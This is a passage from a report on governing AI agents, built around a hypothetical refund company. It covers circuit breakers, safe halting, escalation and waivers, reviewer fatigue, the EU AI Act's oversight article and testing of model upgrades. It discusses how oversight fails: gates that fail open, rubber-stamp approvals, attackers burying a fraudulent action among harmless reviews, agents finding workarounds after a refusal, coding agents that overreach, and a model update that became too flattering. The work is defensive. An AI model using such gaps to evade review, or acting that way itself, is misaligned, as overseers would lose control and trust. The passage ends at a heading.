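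Agents that run the same model also tend to fail together. In one experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave agents retail and financial tasks, some of which involved applying a refund policy. When two agents used the same model and worked without seeing each other's output, both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When the two agents used different models, the figure was about 62% to 64%. If agent 4 accepts a forged photograph, the other 11 may well accept it too, and suspending agent 4 alone would mostly send the fraudsters to them.

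The company can use the same rule to compare its options. The losses and costs below are invented, and the last column uses the 15.4% probability from a single failed check.

| Response | Loss prevented if the fault is real | Cost | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend agent 4 | $16,700 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Return all 12 agents to the previous version | $180,000 | $6,000 | $21,700 |
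| Suspend refunds by all 12 agents | $200,000 | $10,000 | $20,800 |
| Stop all 12 agents completely | $200,000 | $50,000 | −$19,200 |

Stopping everything would be a poor choice here even if the fault were certain, because it would prevent no more loss than suspending refunds and would cost five times as much. A wider halt is justified only if it prevents enough extra loss to cover its extra cost. Control SI-4(7) in the NIST catalogue is based on a similar idea: organisations define the "least-disruptive actions" that a system takes when it detects suspicious events. FedRAMP doesn't include this control in any of its classes.

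The two middle rows are degraded modes, in which the service keeps running but can do less. An agent in read-only mode can look up orders but can't change anything. With fewer permissions, it might still pay refunds below $25 or prepare larger ones for a person to send. Each mode suits particular faults. If the concern is a data leak, read-only mode must also block messages. Returning to an earlier version won't help if the fault is in the policy file or in a change that the model's supplier made to both versions. It is also possible only if the company has kept the earlier version and tested switching back to it.

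A circuit breaker lets software switch modes without waiting for a person. It counts failures or delays in a service that other services depend on, and moves to a preset fallback when there are too many. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, repeated timeouts of the safety check trip a breaker that puts the whole deployment into a degraded mode. Microsoft requires a breaker for slow policy evaluation, but only at the Advanced level of conformance to its Agent Governance Toolkit. The fallback needs as much thought as the trigger, because if the breaker simply bypasses the slow check, the gate fails open under heavy load.

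### Reaching a safe state

Cutting off an agent in the middle of a task can leave a payment sent but unrecorded. Control SC-24 therefore requires a system to fail to a known state. The organisation lists the failures it is planning for, the components they affect, the state each failure should leave the system in, and the information that must be preserved, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-24*. Preserving this information makes it easier to restart and resume work, according to NIST's *Fail to Known State*.

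At the refund company, software outside the agents should halt the system, since the fault may affect the agents' behaviour. It first stops assigning customers to the agents. It then sorts the open refunds by how far each has got. The gate holds those that have not reached the payment system. The software waits for the payment system to confirm or reject payments already sent. It also blocks the payment key at the gate, so no agent can start a new payment.

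Before anybody restarts an agent, the company should save:

- the failed check's inputs, result and time, with the version of the rule it applied
- the fingerprint of the running configuration
- the agent's steps so far, including tool results
- each open refund's status and unique payment number
- any approvals that are pending or unused

The payment number lets the payment system reject a duplicate if the agent tries again after the restart. The other records help staff find out what happened. Some of them may exist only in the agent's working memory, which a restart clears, so they should be saved beforehand where the agent has no permission to edit them.

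A migration has few safe stopping points, so its designers have to create them. The agent can move orders in small batches that either finish completely or leave no trace. The gate checks the plan before the first batch and the state of both databases between batches. If the policy engine goes offline during a batch, the agent may finish that batch but not start another. In the hospital, the agent can stop safely once a substitute has taken over, such as a nurse who telephones urgent results to the wards.

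Operators also need instructions. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* describes a control under which the system alerts operators and gives them specific instructions, which may be to restore settings, shut down processes, restart, call a named person or do nothing.

Recovery procedures can fail too. Qin and colleagues tested theirs in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. When conditions drifted during a task, unsafe execution continued 100% of the time without their governance layer and 22.2% of the time with it. Recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time with the layer. If a robot fails to recover, a person must be able to take control of it, and their design provides for this.

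### Halting rules in standards and agent designs

The NIST catalogue leaves the response largely to the organisation. Under SI-6(d), a failed test of a security function leads to a shutdown, a restart or another action the organisation has defined. SI-7(5) offers a similar choice after an unauthorised change to software or information, but the response must be automatic. FedRAMP applies SI-7(5) only in class D and doesn't prescribe a response. A restart can clear a fault in memory, but if somebody has edited the stored prompt, the agent will load the edited prompt again. A shutdown stops the fault, but it also stops the system's other work. For most agent failures, an action the organisation has defined itself will be the most useful option, provided somebody has written it down beforehand.

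Microsoft's conformance rules allow no such choice. If the policy engine makes an error while evaluating a call, it must deny the call and log the error. Each denial stops only one call, but if the engine fails on every call, all 12 agents lose every tool, including order lookups, and the whole fleet stops. A cryptographic module's error state causes a similar loss of service, but it protects keys whose exposure may be impossible to reverse.

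Some recently proposed systems halt on statistical signs of trouble as well as on broken rules. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents with different owners, governed by contracts on a blockchain. A module called the Guardian freezes a task if an agent makes more than 40 tool calls, if the task generates more than 120 messages, or if the agent's reasoning departs from its usual pattern by more than two standard deviations. The first two limits are exact, although a long but legitimate task might exceed them. The third will produce false alarms. If normal deviations followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal cases would exceed the threshold, or around 90 false freezes a day for the refund company's 4,000 daily actions. A threshold of three standard deviations would produce about five.

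If the Guardian freezes the same agent's work three to six times within 20 minutes, it also declares an emergency stop for everyone under the same contract. The threshold is higher for agents with better reputations. A human panel can exclude false alarms from the count, but only within those 20 minutes. A single owner willing to risk a deposit could therefore stop its competitors by having one agent exceed the 40-call limit in a few tasks. The Guardian's pseudocode has a function for unfreezing a task but none for ending the emergency stop. *AgentCity* is a design, and no model had yet been chosen for its planned experiment.

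Marín and Chaudhary describe RiskGate, a system with two statistical triggers. One compares the recent mix of tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference period and blocks actions if the difference is too large. They set the thresholds so that the two comparisons together have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the refund company treated its 4,000 daily actions as one stream and repeated the comparisons every 300 actions, it could still expect a false block about once a week.

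The other trigger is a kill switch monitoring the component that learns RiskGate's thresholds. If that component becomes unstable, the switch restores fixed, cautious thresholds, and a failsafe blocks every tool that isn't on a list of safe ones. Doubt about the check is enough to trigger this halt, even if nothing suggests that the agent has broken a rule. The list of safe tools limits the disruption, since the agents could still look up orders.

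RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten limits but never relax them, and when it can tighten no further, it stops the system. This prevents an attacker from tricking the controller into relaxing its limits, but an overcautious setting also stays in place until a person changes it or the slower learning component adjusts. Marín and Chaudhary haven't measured how often any of this would happen in use, and they don't specify what RiskGate should do if one of its own checks hangs without returning an error. Kubernetes and *The Alignment Flywheel* set a time limit and treat a check that exceeds it as one that couldn't run.

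## How people resolve a blocked check

The team leader who approved agent 4's $180 refund had an easy case because the rule required a person's approval. Other blocks take more work to resolve. Suppose at 15:05 agent 9 proposes to refund $60 for a kettle to a card ending in 4417, but the customer paid with a card ending in 2093. The company pays refunds only to the card the customer used, so the gate holds the payment. A person has to find out whether the agent copied the wrong number, the customer is a fraudster or the rule is wrong, and then close the case.

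### From block to record

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) specifies an escalation procedure for blocked checks. Under this procedure, the software collects the agent's current state, the context for the decision and the identity of whoever has authority to make it. It then registers a pending request with that authority and suspends the agent until a response arrives. The paper's tests cover only the core of a policy engine, so they don't show how well escalation works with real reviewers.

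The pending request has to survive a restart. For an action that is about to run, Tallam requires the software to save the full call, a token that prevents duplicate execution, and a checkpoint from just before the action. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe AgentRunner, which runs in production on a platform for managing chains of stores. When AgentRunner rates a tool call as too risky, it stops the call and stores the task in a checkpoint as "pending approval". After a restart, it rebuilds the task from that checkpoint alone. If the refund company had such a system and its server crashed at 15:15, agent 9's request would still be waiting afterwards, and the money would not have moved.

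The software then notifies a named person, in this case the payments supervisor. A message to a shared inbox is less reliable, because each reader may assume that somebody else has dealt with it.

The information shown to the supervisor matters as much as the choice of supervisor. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which can hide much of what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The supervisor should see the effect of the action instead: $60 would go to card 4417, the customer paid with card 2093, and the company may be unable to get the money back.

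Reviewers should also see the payment records before the agent's explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that a persuasive justification can't sway the verdict. A human reviewer may need the explanation, but can read it after the records.

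In Tallam's specification, the supervisor must then respond with one of six interruptions: pause, escalate again, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll back. The list doesn't include plain approval or refusal, although Tallam's example has a person accept or reject a plan. Anyone who builds the procedure would have to add both.

After the decision, the software runs the check again on current facts, because another agent may have refunded the kettle while the request was waiting. If the gate releases the payment, it uses the saved token. Finally, the software records the original failure, the evidence shown, the decision and its reason, the result of the second check and what happened to the money.

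### Five ways to close the case

The supervisor can close the kettle case in five ways, depending on what went wrong.

| Resolution | When it fits the kettle refund | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and retest | Agent 9 copied the wrong card number | The original and corrected calls, who or what made the correction, and the new result |
| Roll back | A prompt change that morning makes agents pick wrong cards | The version withdrawn, the version restored, payments made in between, and the result of a new check |
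| Reject | The customer can't show that card 4417 is theirs | The reason, who decided, and what the company told the customer |
| Correct the check | The bank renewed the card under a new number, and the rule compares only numbers | Proof that the check was wrong, the old and new rules, who approved the change, and the new result |
| Grant a waiver | The customer has closed the old account and proved their identity | The failed result, the exact payment allowed, the reason, the owner and the expiry date |

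An inconclusive result needs more test runs before any of these fits.

Rolling back to an earlier version prevents further errors but doesn't recover money already paid. Tallam therefore pairs actions with compensating actions where these exist, and requires the policy to explicitly permit irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. If the supervisor refuses the payment to card 4417, agent 9 might offer a $60 voucher instead. That may be a good solution if the customer is honest and a bad one if the customer is a fraudster, so the supervisor should state whether the refusal covers only the payment method or the whole refund.

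Correcting a check is the easiest resolution to abuse, because anyone who wants a release can call the check faulty. The company should test the corrected check on old cases, including some it should block, before applying it to the current case.

Pan and Hou report that AgentRunner's Critic, a model that reviews plans before they run, has a false positive rate of 5–8%. The software resolves about 70% of these false alarms automatically, and trusted users can release others with one click and no full re-review, but neither fixes the check that raised the alarm. If the Critic's stated confidence is below 0.6, its block becomes a warning, so the gate lets the plan through when the Critic is unsure.

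### Waivers

A waiver leaves the check's result as "failed". When the software reruns the check on the kettle refund, the check fails again because the cards still don't match. The gate releases the payment only because there is a valid waiver for that order, card and amount. The coffee machine refund needed no waiver because it passed its second check after the team leader approved it.

If the software instead changed the result to "passed" whenever a supervisor approved an exception, 30 waivers a month for closed accounts would look like ordinary refunds, and nobody would notice that the rule needs a provision for closed accounts. An auditor also could not tell which payments had relied on a supervisor's judgement.

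Complete paperwork should not replace a person's decision. In the policy engine that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built, a request to put new software into production goes to a person even if it includes an approved change ticket, test evidence and a rollback plan. The documents show that the preparation is complete, but a person still has to accept responsibility for the change.

Every waiver needs an owner who is accountable for the risk and must end the waiver, renew it or arrange a permanent fix. It also needs an expiry date, because the facts that justified it change, and a waiver that never expires is in effect a new rule that nobody approved as a rule.

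Such permissions accumulate in coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands skip the approval prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter, such as Python, which can run almost anything. Claude Code now sets the broadest rules aside in auto mode, where the classifier replaces most prompts.

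The company should make some rules impossible to waive. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve "hard denies", a category that includes sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Who may clear a block

The person who wants the release should supply evidence, and somebody else should decide. A team leader with a customer satisfaction target has a reason to believe the story about the closed account. The payments supervisor can ask for better proof without missing a target.

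AgentRunner applies this separation to its models. One proposes an action, another reviews it, and separate software carries it out. Pan and Hou tested the framework on 537 tasks from its production platform and found that removing the reviewing model raised the rate of unreviewed risky operations from 0.5% to 6.3%. The increase is partly true by definition, since removing a reviewer leaves more work unreviewed. The result is also weak evidence about people, who can have interests in the outcome that a separate process doesn't.

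Coding agents usually lack this separation, because the developer who approves a command also wants the task finished. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving approvals under pressure to deliver. If a very small company has nobody else to ask, the next best safeguard is a later review by an outsider.

Sometimes waiting for the right person does more harm than acting without them. Suppose a check blocks a hospital's AI agent from sending an urgent laboratory result to a doctor who started that morning and isn't yet on the approved list. The nurse in charge can confirm who the doctor is, but can't reach the administrator who controls the list. An emergency override lets the nurse release that one message.

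An override is a waiver that somebody grants first and justifies afterwards, so it needs tighter limits than an ordinary waiver. The nurse should state a reason and use a personal credential, and the permission should cover one message and expire within the hour. The software should notify the administrator at once and store the record where the nurse can't edit it. A different person should review the decision on the next working day. If staff use the override every week, the reviewer should check how quickly the hospital adds new doctors to the list.

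### When nobody answers

The supervisor may be in a meeting when agent 9's request arrives. Tallam's definition of escalation has no time limit, so the request could go unanswered indefinitely. Tallam's pause has an optional time limit, but the agent resumes when it expires. If the refund could then go through without another check, a fraudster could get it just by waiting.

Denying a payment request when the review times out is safer, but it can be unfair because the company refuses a request that nobody there has read. Escalating to a second person reduces the number of these refusals. Suppose 100 requests arrive in a day and each reviewer leaves 10% unanswered for half an hour. If the system denies requests after the first half hour, 10 customers are refused without a review. If a second person gets another half hour and misses requests independently of the first, only one customer is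 refused without a review, although the other nine wait longer.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that one reviewer's silence is independent of another's. If the first reviewer is silent because the whole team is overloaded, the second is probably overloaded too, and forwarding the request only adds to a second queue. The company could try one deputy and deny the request if the deputy doesn't answer either. It should record the outcome as "unanswered", because nobody has found anything wrong with the refund, and let the customer apply again.

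Claude Code escalates in the other direction, from software to a person. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops relying on the classifier and asks the user. When it runs without a user interface, it has nobody to ask, so it ends the process, as Anthropic explains. That is reasonable for an overnight coding job, which somebody can restart in the morning. The hospital can't leave its laboratory results until morning, so it needs a short time limit with an on-call deputy.

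### How many cases reviewers can handle

If 5% of the refund company's 4,000 daily actions escalate, reviewers receive 200 cases a day. At six minutes per case, three reviewers working six hours each can handle 180, so the backlog grows by 20 cases every day.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting the amount of AI output that reaches human reviewers, gives a formula for the backlog:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

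$Q_t$ is the review time needed to clear the backlog at the start of day $t$, $A_t$ is the time needed to review that day's new cases, and $K$ is the review time available each day. With $A_t = 20$ hours and $K = 18$ hours, the backlog grows by two hours a day. After 20 working days it reaches 40 hours, or 400 cases, and a new request waits more than two days for review.

At a 2% rate, 80 cases arrive each day and take eight hours to review. That leaves the three reviewers with a combined 10 spare hours a day, enough to clear the 400-case backlog in four days. Two reviewers could also handle the daily cases if the third were absent. At 5%, one absence would raise the daily shortfall from 20 cases to 80. The team can just keep up at 4.5%, but it needs a lower rate to allow for sick days and busy days.

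Hiring a fourth reviewer would solve the problem at 5%, but cutting unnecessary escalations may be cheaper. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend four measures of review load: the false-review rate, the time cases spend in the queue, the load on reviewers and the reasons that keep recurring. The false-review rate is the share of all cases that the system sends to a person when it could have allowed them.

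In their test on 150 constructed cases, this rate was 20%. Reviewers would have seen a higher rate, because 30 of the 50 cases that reached them (60%) didn't need a person. If the same were true of the refund company's 200 daily cases, more precise rules would reduce those to 80, the 2% rate.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 4,000 actions a day, that difference would be 384 reviews.

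Overloaded teams rarely just let the queue grow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how reviewers instead begin to skim or the team weakens the gate. At a 5% rate, the refund company's reviewers could keep up by spending 5.4 minutes on each case instead of six, which hardly seems like skimming. At 10%, they would have 2.7 minutes. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, approval is still formally required but no longer based on understanding. That argument is conceptual, but there are now measurements of how carefully people approve.

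### Evidence on habitual approval

Anthropic says that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, having earlier put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands may be safe. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

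The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness is a likely reason, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers stopped six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through, so a second look of this kind would add little.

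These results come from the company that sells the classifier, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

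Smaller studies help explain why people click through prompts. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do, with some incidents involving both. Incident reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

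People still make mistakes when they have more time and a real task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the visible checks. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent faults, even though they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

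Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Experience with Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. They caught half of the silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate.

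Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Measuring only reviewers' speed and confidence would therefore have overstated the interface's benefit.

### The case for human review

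*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should assess agents' actions while the agents work, because some errors are irreversible and testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions. This is a good argument for checking actions as they happen, but the evidence from permission prompts suggests that most people can't do so hundreds of times a day.

More review can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ cases and then tires. After $\ell$ cases, the chance of a correct review is

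$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big).$$

In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be right 60% of the time after 45 cases. With a capacity of 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through when every action was escalated, compared with 22% when 72% of actions were escalated. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of escalating less follows from the assumed fatigue. No human reviewers took part. Anthropic's testers did get worse during a session, but they started far below the perfect reliability that the simulation assumes.

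In the same model, an attacker could surround one malicious action with harmless ones that also need review. With a capacity of 25 and a gate that escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a gate that escalated 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100. Someone planning a fraudulent refund could likewise send dozens of odd but honest complaints first.

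These findings are evidence against asking people about everything, but there is still a strong case for asking them about a few things. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more real problems than blanket oversight at the same 1% false-positive rate. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but they suggest that people engage with questions they can judge.

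People also have information that software lacks. Anthropic found that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which a coding agent had overreached. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The user could have settled the question of consent in a few seconds. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

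For the refund company, this means sending reviewers the cases that depend on a fact or judgement the policy engine lacks, such as whether a customer really closed an account. It should also test the reviewers by occasionally inserting a forged request that can't lead to a payment, then telling them whether they caught it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent faults that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their first-round results, although practice may explain some of the gain.

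The company should be careful about letting software relax a rule because reviewers always approve a certain request, since they may be approving it out of fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises this concern about tools that use earlier decisions to predict or adjust permissions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. A system that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the refund agents probably wouldn't be.

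Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. (This differs from an emergency override, which releases an action that a gate has blocked.) To address habitual approval, the article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

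Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

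*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective oversight as a requirement that traditional testing methods can't easily address. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works and that a named person receives each alert, but these checks don't show whether that person would notice a bad decision. Article 14 sets no maximum caseload, minimum time per case or required detection rate. Under the amended Act, the Commission is to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could address these points.

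## Change control for new versions

When an engineer at the refund company rewrites a prompt, corrects a faulty rule or moves the agents to a newer model, the company needs a new baseline. Change control is the procedure for proposing, testing, approving and introducing such a change, and for reversing it if necessary. Without change control, the comparison at 7:55 would show only that each agent matches the last version someone saved.

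### What to retest after a change

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, notes that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. Repeating every test after every edit would take too long, so the company needs a list of which tests to run after each kind of change.

| What changes | Example | What to retest |
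|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier offers a newer version | All behaviour tests, and whether tool calls still have the format the gate expects |
| Prompt | Agents should ask fewer questions | Behaviour tests, starting with complaints where a skipped question matters |
| Tool | The payment tool accepts partial refunds | The tool's gate, with calls it should allow and calls it should stop, and every task that uses the tool |
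| Permission | Agents may read customers' addresses | What the agent can now do by combining this access with its other tools |
| Retrieved data | The returns handbook has a new edition | Complaints that the new text affects, and whether the text contains hidden instructions |
| Policy | The refund limit rises to $150 | Last month's refunds under the old and new rules, and mock refunds just above and below the limit |
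| The check itself | A different model grades the test runs | Cases with known answers, and the current version of the agent |

A new model needs the widest retest because nobody can predict which behaviour will stay the same. Only some updates to retrieved data should require a retest. Order records change all day, and the company can't retest its agents after each sale. But an edit to a returns handbook should require a retest, because agents follow the handbook much as they follow the prompt.

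Some relevant changes don't alter any files. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, includes changes to human oversight among those that can alter a system's risk. If the refund company halves its team of reviewers, all 12 fingerprints will still match, but the remaining reviewers may review less carefully.

Changing one system can also cause a fault in another that hasn't changed. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. If an update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, the ward system may perform worse because its developers validated it on the old ratings. The retest list should therefore include every system that uses the changed component's output.

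### Why a changed check needs its own approval

Suppose the old refund prompt scored 85% under the old grader, and a new prompt scores 92% under a new one. The team can't tell how much of the gain comes from the prompt until it runs the old prompt under the new grader. If that run scores 91%, the change of grader accounts for six of the seven points.

The company can avoid this confusion by using cases with known answers to approve the grader before testing the prompt. The people who want the prompt released shouldn't approve the grader, just as they shouldn't clear their own blocks. An error in a check lasts longer than an error in one version, because every later version has to pass the same check. After tightening a check, the company should rerun it on the version already in service, which may no longer pass.

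A check can also lose its independence if it has too much information about the agent. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) tested a pipeline that repeatedly revises an agent and decides whether to release each revision. A language model described the agent's failures, normally without seeing its prompt or code. When the model could see them, the agent's pass rate on the web tasks used for development rose from 78.5% to 83.5%, but its score on held-out test tasks fell from 34.2% to 32.5%. The number of previously passing development tasks that then failed rose from 18 to 40. The fall in the test score is small, but the pattern suggests that the revisions overfitted to the development tasks.

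### An upgrade pipeline, step by step

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose a pipeline for upgrading a robot's skills, such as grasping an object. A new version starts as a candidate with no control over the robot, and four compatibility checks determine how far it may go:

- **Structural compatibility:** The surrounding software must still be able to call the new version. The check compares inputs, outputs and dependencies, and a mismatch leads to immediate rejection.
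- **Policy sufficiency:** The existing rules must cover what the new version can do. A candidate that asks for wider permissions may need new rules or a person's approval.
- **Behavioural stability:** The check compares success, duration, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries with those of the old version. A candidate can fail even if it completes more tasks.
- **Readiness to recover:** Rollback, fallback and safe stopping must still work if the new version fails.

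Qin and colleagues give the example of a grasping skill whose new version presses 40% harder and skips an alignment step. The new version succeeds more often, and each grasp stays below the force limit, so a gate that checks single actions would allow every grasp. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure depended on the alignment step, so the checks on behaviour and recovery would stop the upgrade.

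The pipeline has seven stages, which the refund company could adapt for a new model:

1. **Registration.** The company records the candidate's origin, permissions and dependencies. No customer reaches it yet.
2. **Compatibility validation.** Software checks that the candidate's tool calls have the right format and that the policy file covers them.
3. **Sandbox evaluation.** The candidate handles test complaints in isolation, including some with missing photographs or a slow payment system.
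4. **Shadow deployment.** The candidate receives the same live complaints as the current version, but the software discards its proposed refunds and messages after recording them.
5. **Gated activation.** If the earlier results meet the thresholds, the candidate starts work, possibly with a lower refund limit.
6. **Online monitoring.** Software watches for drift and can restrict the candidate, alert a person or start a rollback.
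7. **Rollback and audit.** The company restores the old version if necessary and keeps the full record.

Shadow deployment works less well for conversations than for single decisions. If the candidate version would have asked the customer a different question, nobody knows how the customer would have answered. From that point on, the candidate is responding to a conversation that the old version conducted.

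### The pipeline in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested the pipeline on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They prepared six sound upgrades and eight with planted faults for each of these three skills. The early compatibility checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 sound ones. The other six faulty upgrades scored just above the threshold and went on to the later stages.

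A longer experiment compared three strategies over six rounds of upgrades. The table gives averages for the last round over 15 runs.

| | Never upgrade | Activate every upgrade | Use the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Task runs that broke a policy or nearly did | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

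The safety results strongly favour the pipeline over immediate activation. However, immediate activation raised average task completion by 7.4 percentage points and the pipeline raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that the pipeline preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. With only 15 runs, the difference in task completion could be chance.

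Another test applied three levels of strictness, from simulation to a workspace shared with people. The pipeline stopped every faulty upgrade at every level. However, a measure labelled "false accept rate" rose from 54% to 64% as the rules became stricter. Since no faulty upgrade got through, this is probably the share of sound upgrades that the pipeline rejected. If so, catching every faulty upgrade meant also rejecting more than half of the sound ones.

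About 40% of the regressions detected in the two trial stages appeared only in shadow deployment. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, which depended on live timing. The live system was itself a simulation, with no physical robot.

Even in a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly, rollback succeeded in only 79.6% of attempts after the experimenters disturbed an activated upgrade with sensor noise, delays or changed conditions. They estimated that success would drop to 58.3% if the pipeline admitted upgrades without checking readiness to recover. That estimate comes mostly from existing records rather than a new run of the experiment, but it supports testing rollback before activation.

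The people who designed the checks also chose the faults, which limits these results in the same way as other tests with planted faults.

### Hosted models that change without notice

The pipeline starts when somebody registers a candidate, but a company that uses a model hosted by a supplier may have no candidate to register. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) explains that a supplier can change the model's weights, safety rules or serving software while customers keep using the same address. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o under an existing name, then withdrew it because the model had become too flattering.

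Chishti and colleagues cite two measured cases. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% without a version change. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and put stray characters into some answers.

Ordinary software suppliers usually publish what each function should return, and customers can test against that. A supplier of a general model can't do this for every business that uses it. Its release notes may describe better reasoning but omit that the model now adds a friendly sentence before the data a customer's software has to read. Each customer therefore needs to write its own specification, which Chishti and colleagues call a production contract.

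The customer then groups its tests by risk and sets a separate threshold for each group. In one example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of its database tests, including every mandatory test. All its structured data must be correctly formatted, and none of its code may fail a security test. If any group misses its threshold, a gate holds the update for review.

The refund company might require correct handling of 85% of ordinary complaints, valid tool calls in every test and no proposed payments to the wrong card. Thresholds of 0% and 100% take many runs to check, because five clean runs of one test are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

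Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and login functions remained stable, but structured data changed more between models. Sonnet 4 answered one task in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. One Sonnet 4 function passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. They interpret this as a possible silent change, but it could equally be ordinary variation, since identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another. The trial shows that separate categories can reveal incompatibilities, but it is too small to measure how often suppliers change models silently.

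Whatever its thresholds, the gate can only hold back a new version that the customer can choose whether to adopt. If the supplier changes the model behind an existing name, customers are already receiving the new behaviour when the test fails. The refund company should therefore run a short set of critical tests every day and keep a fallback ready, such as another approved model or a switch that sends all refunds to people.

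### Negative flips

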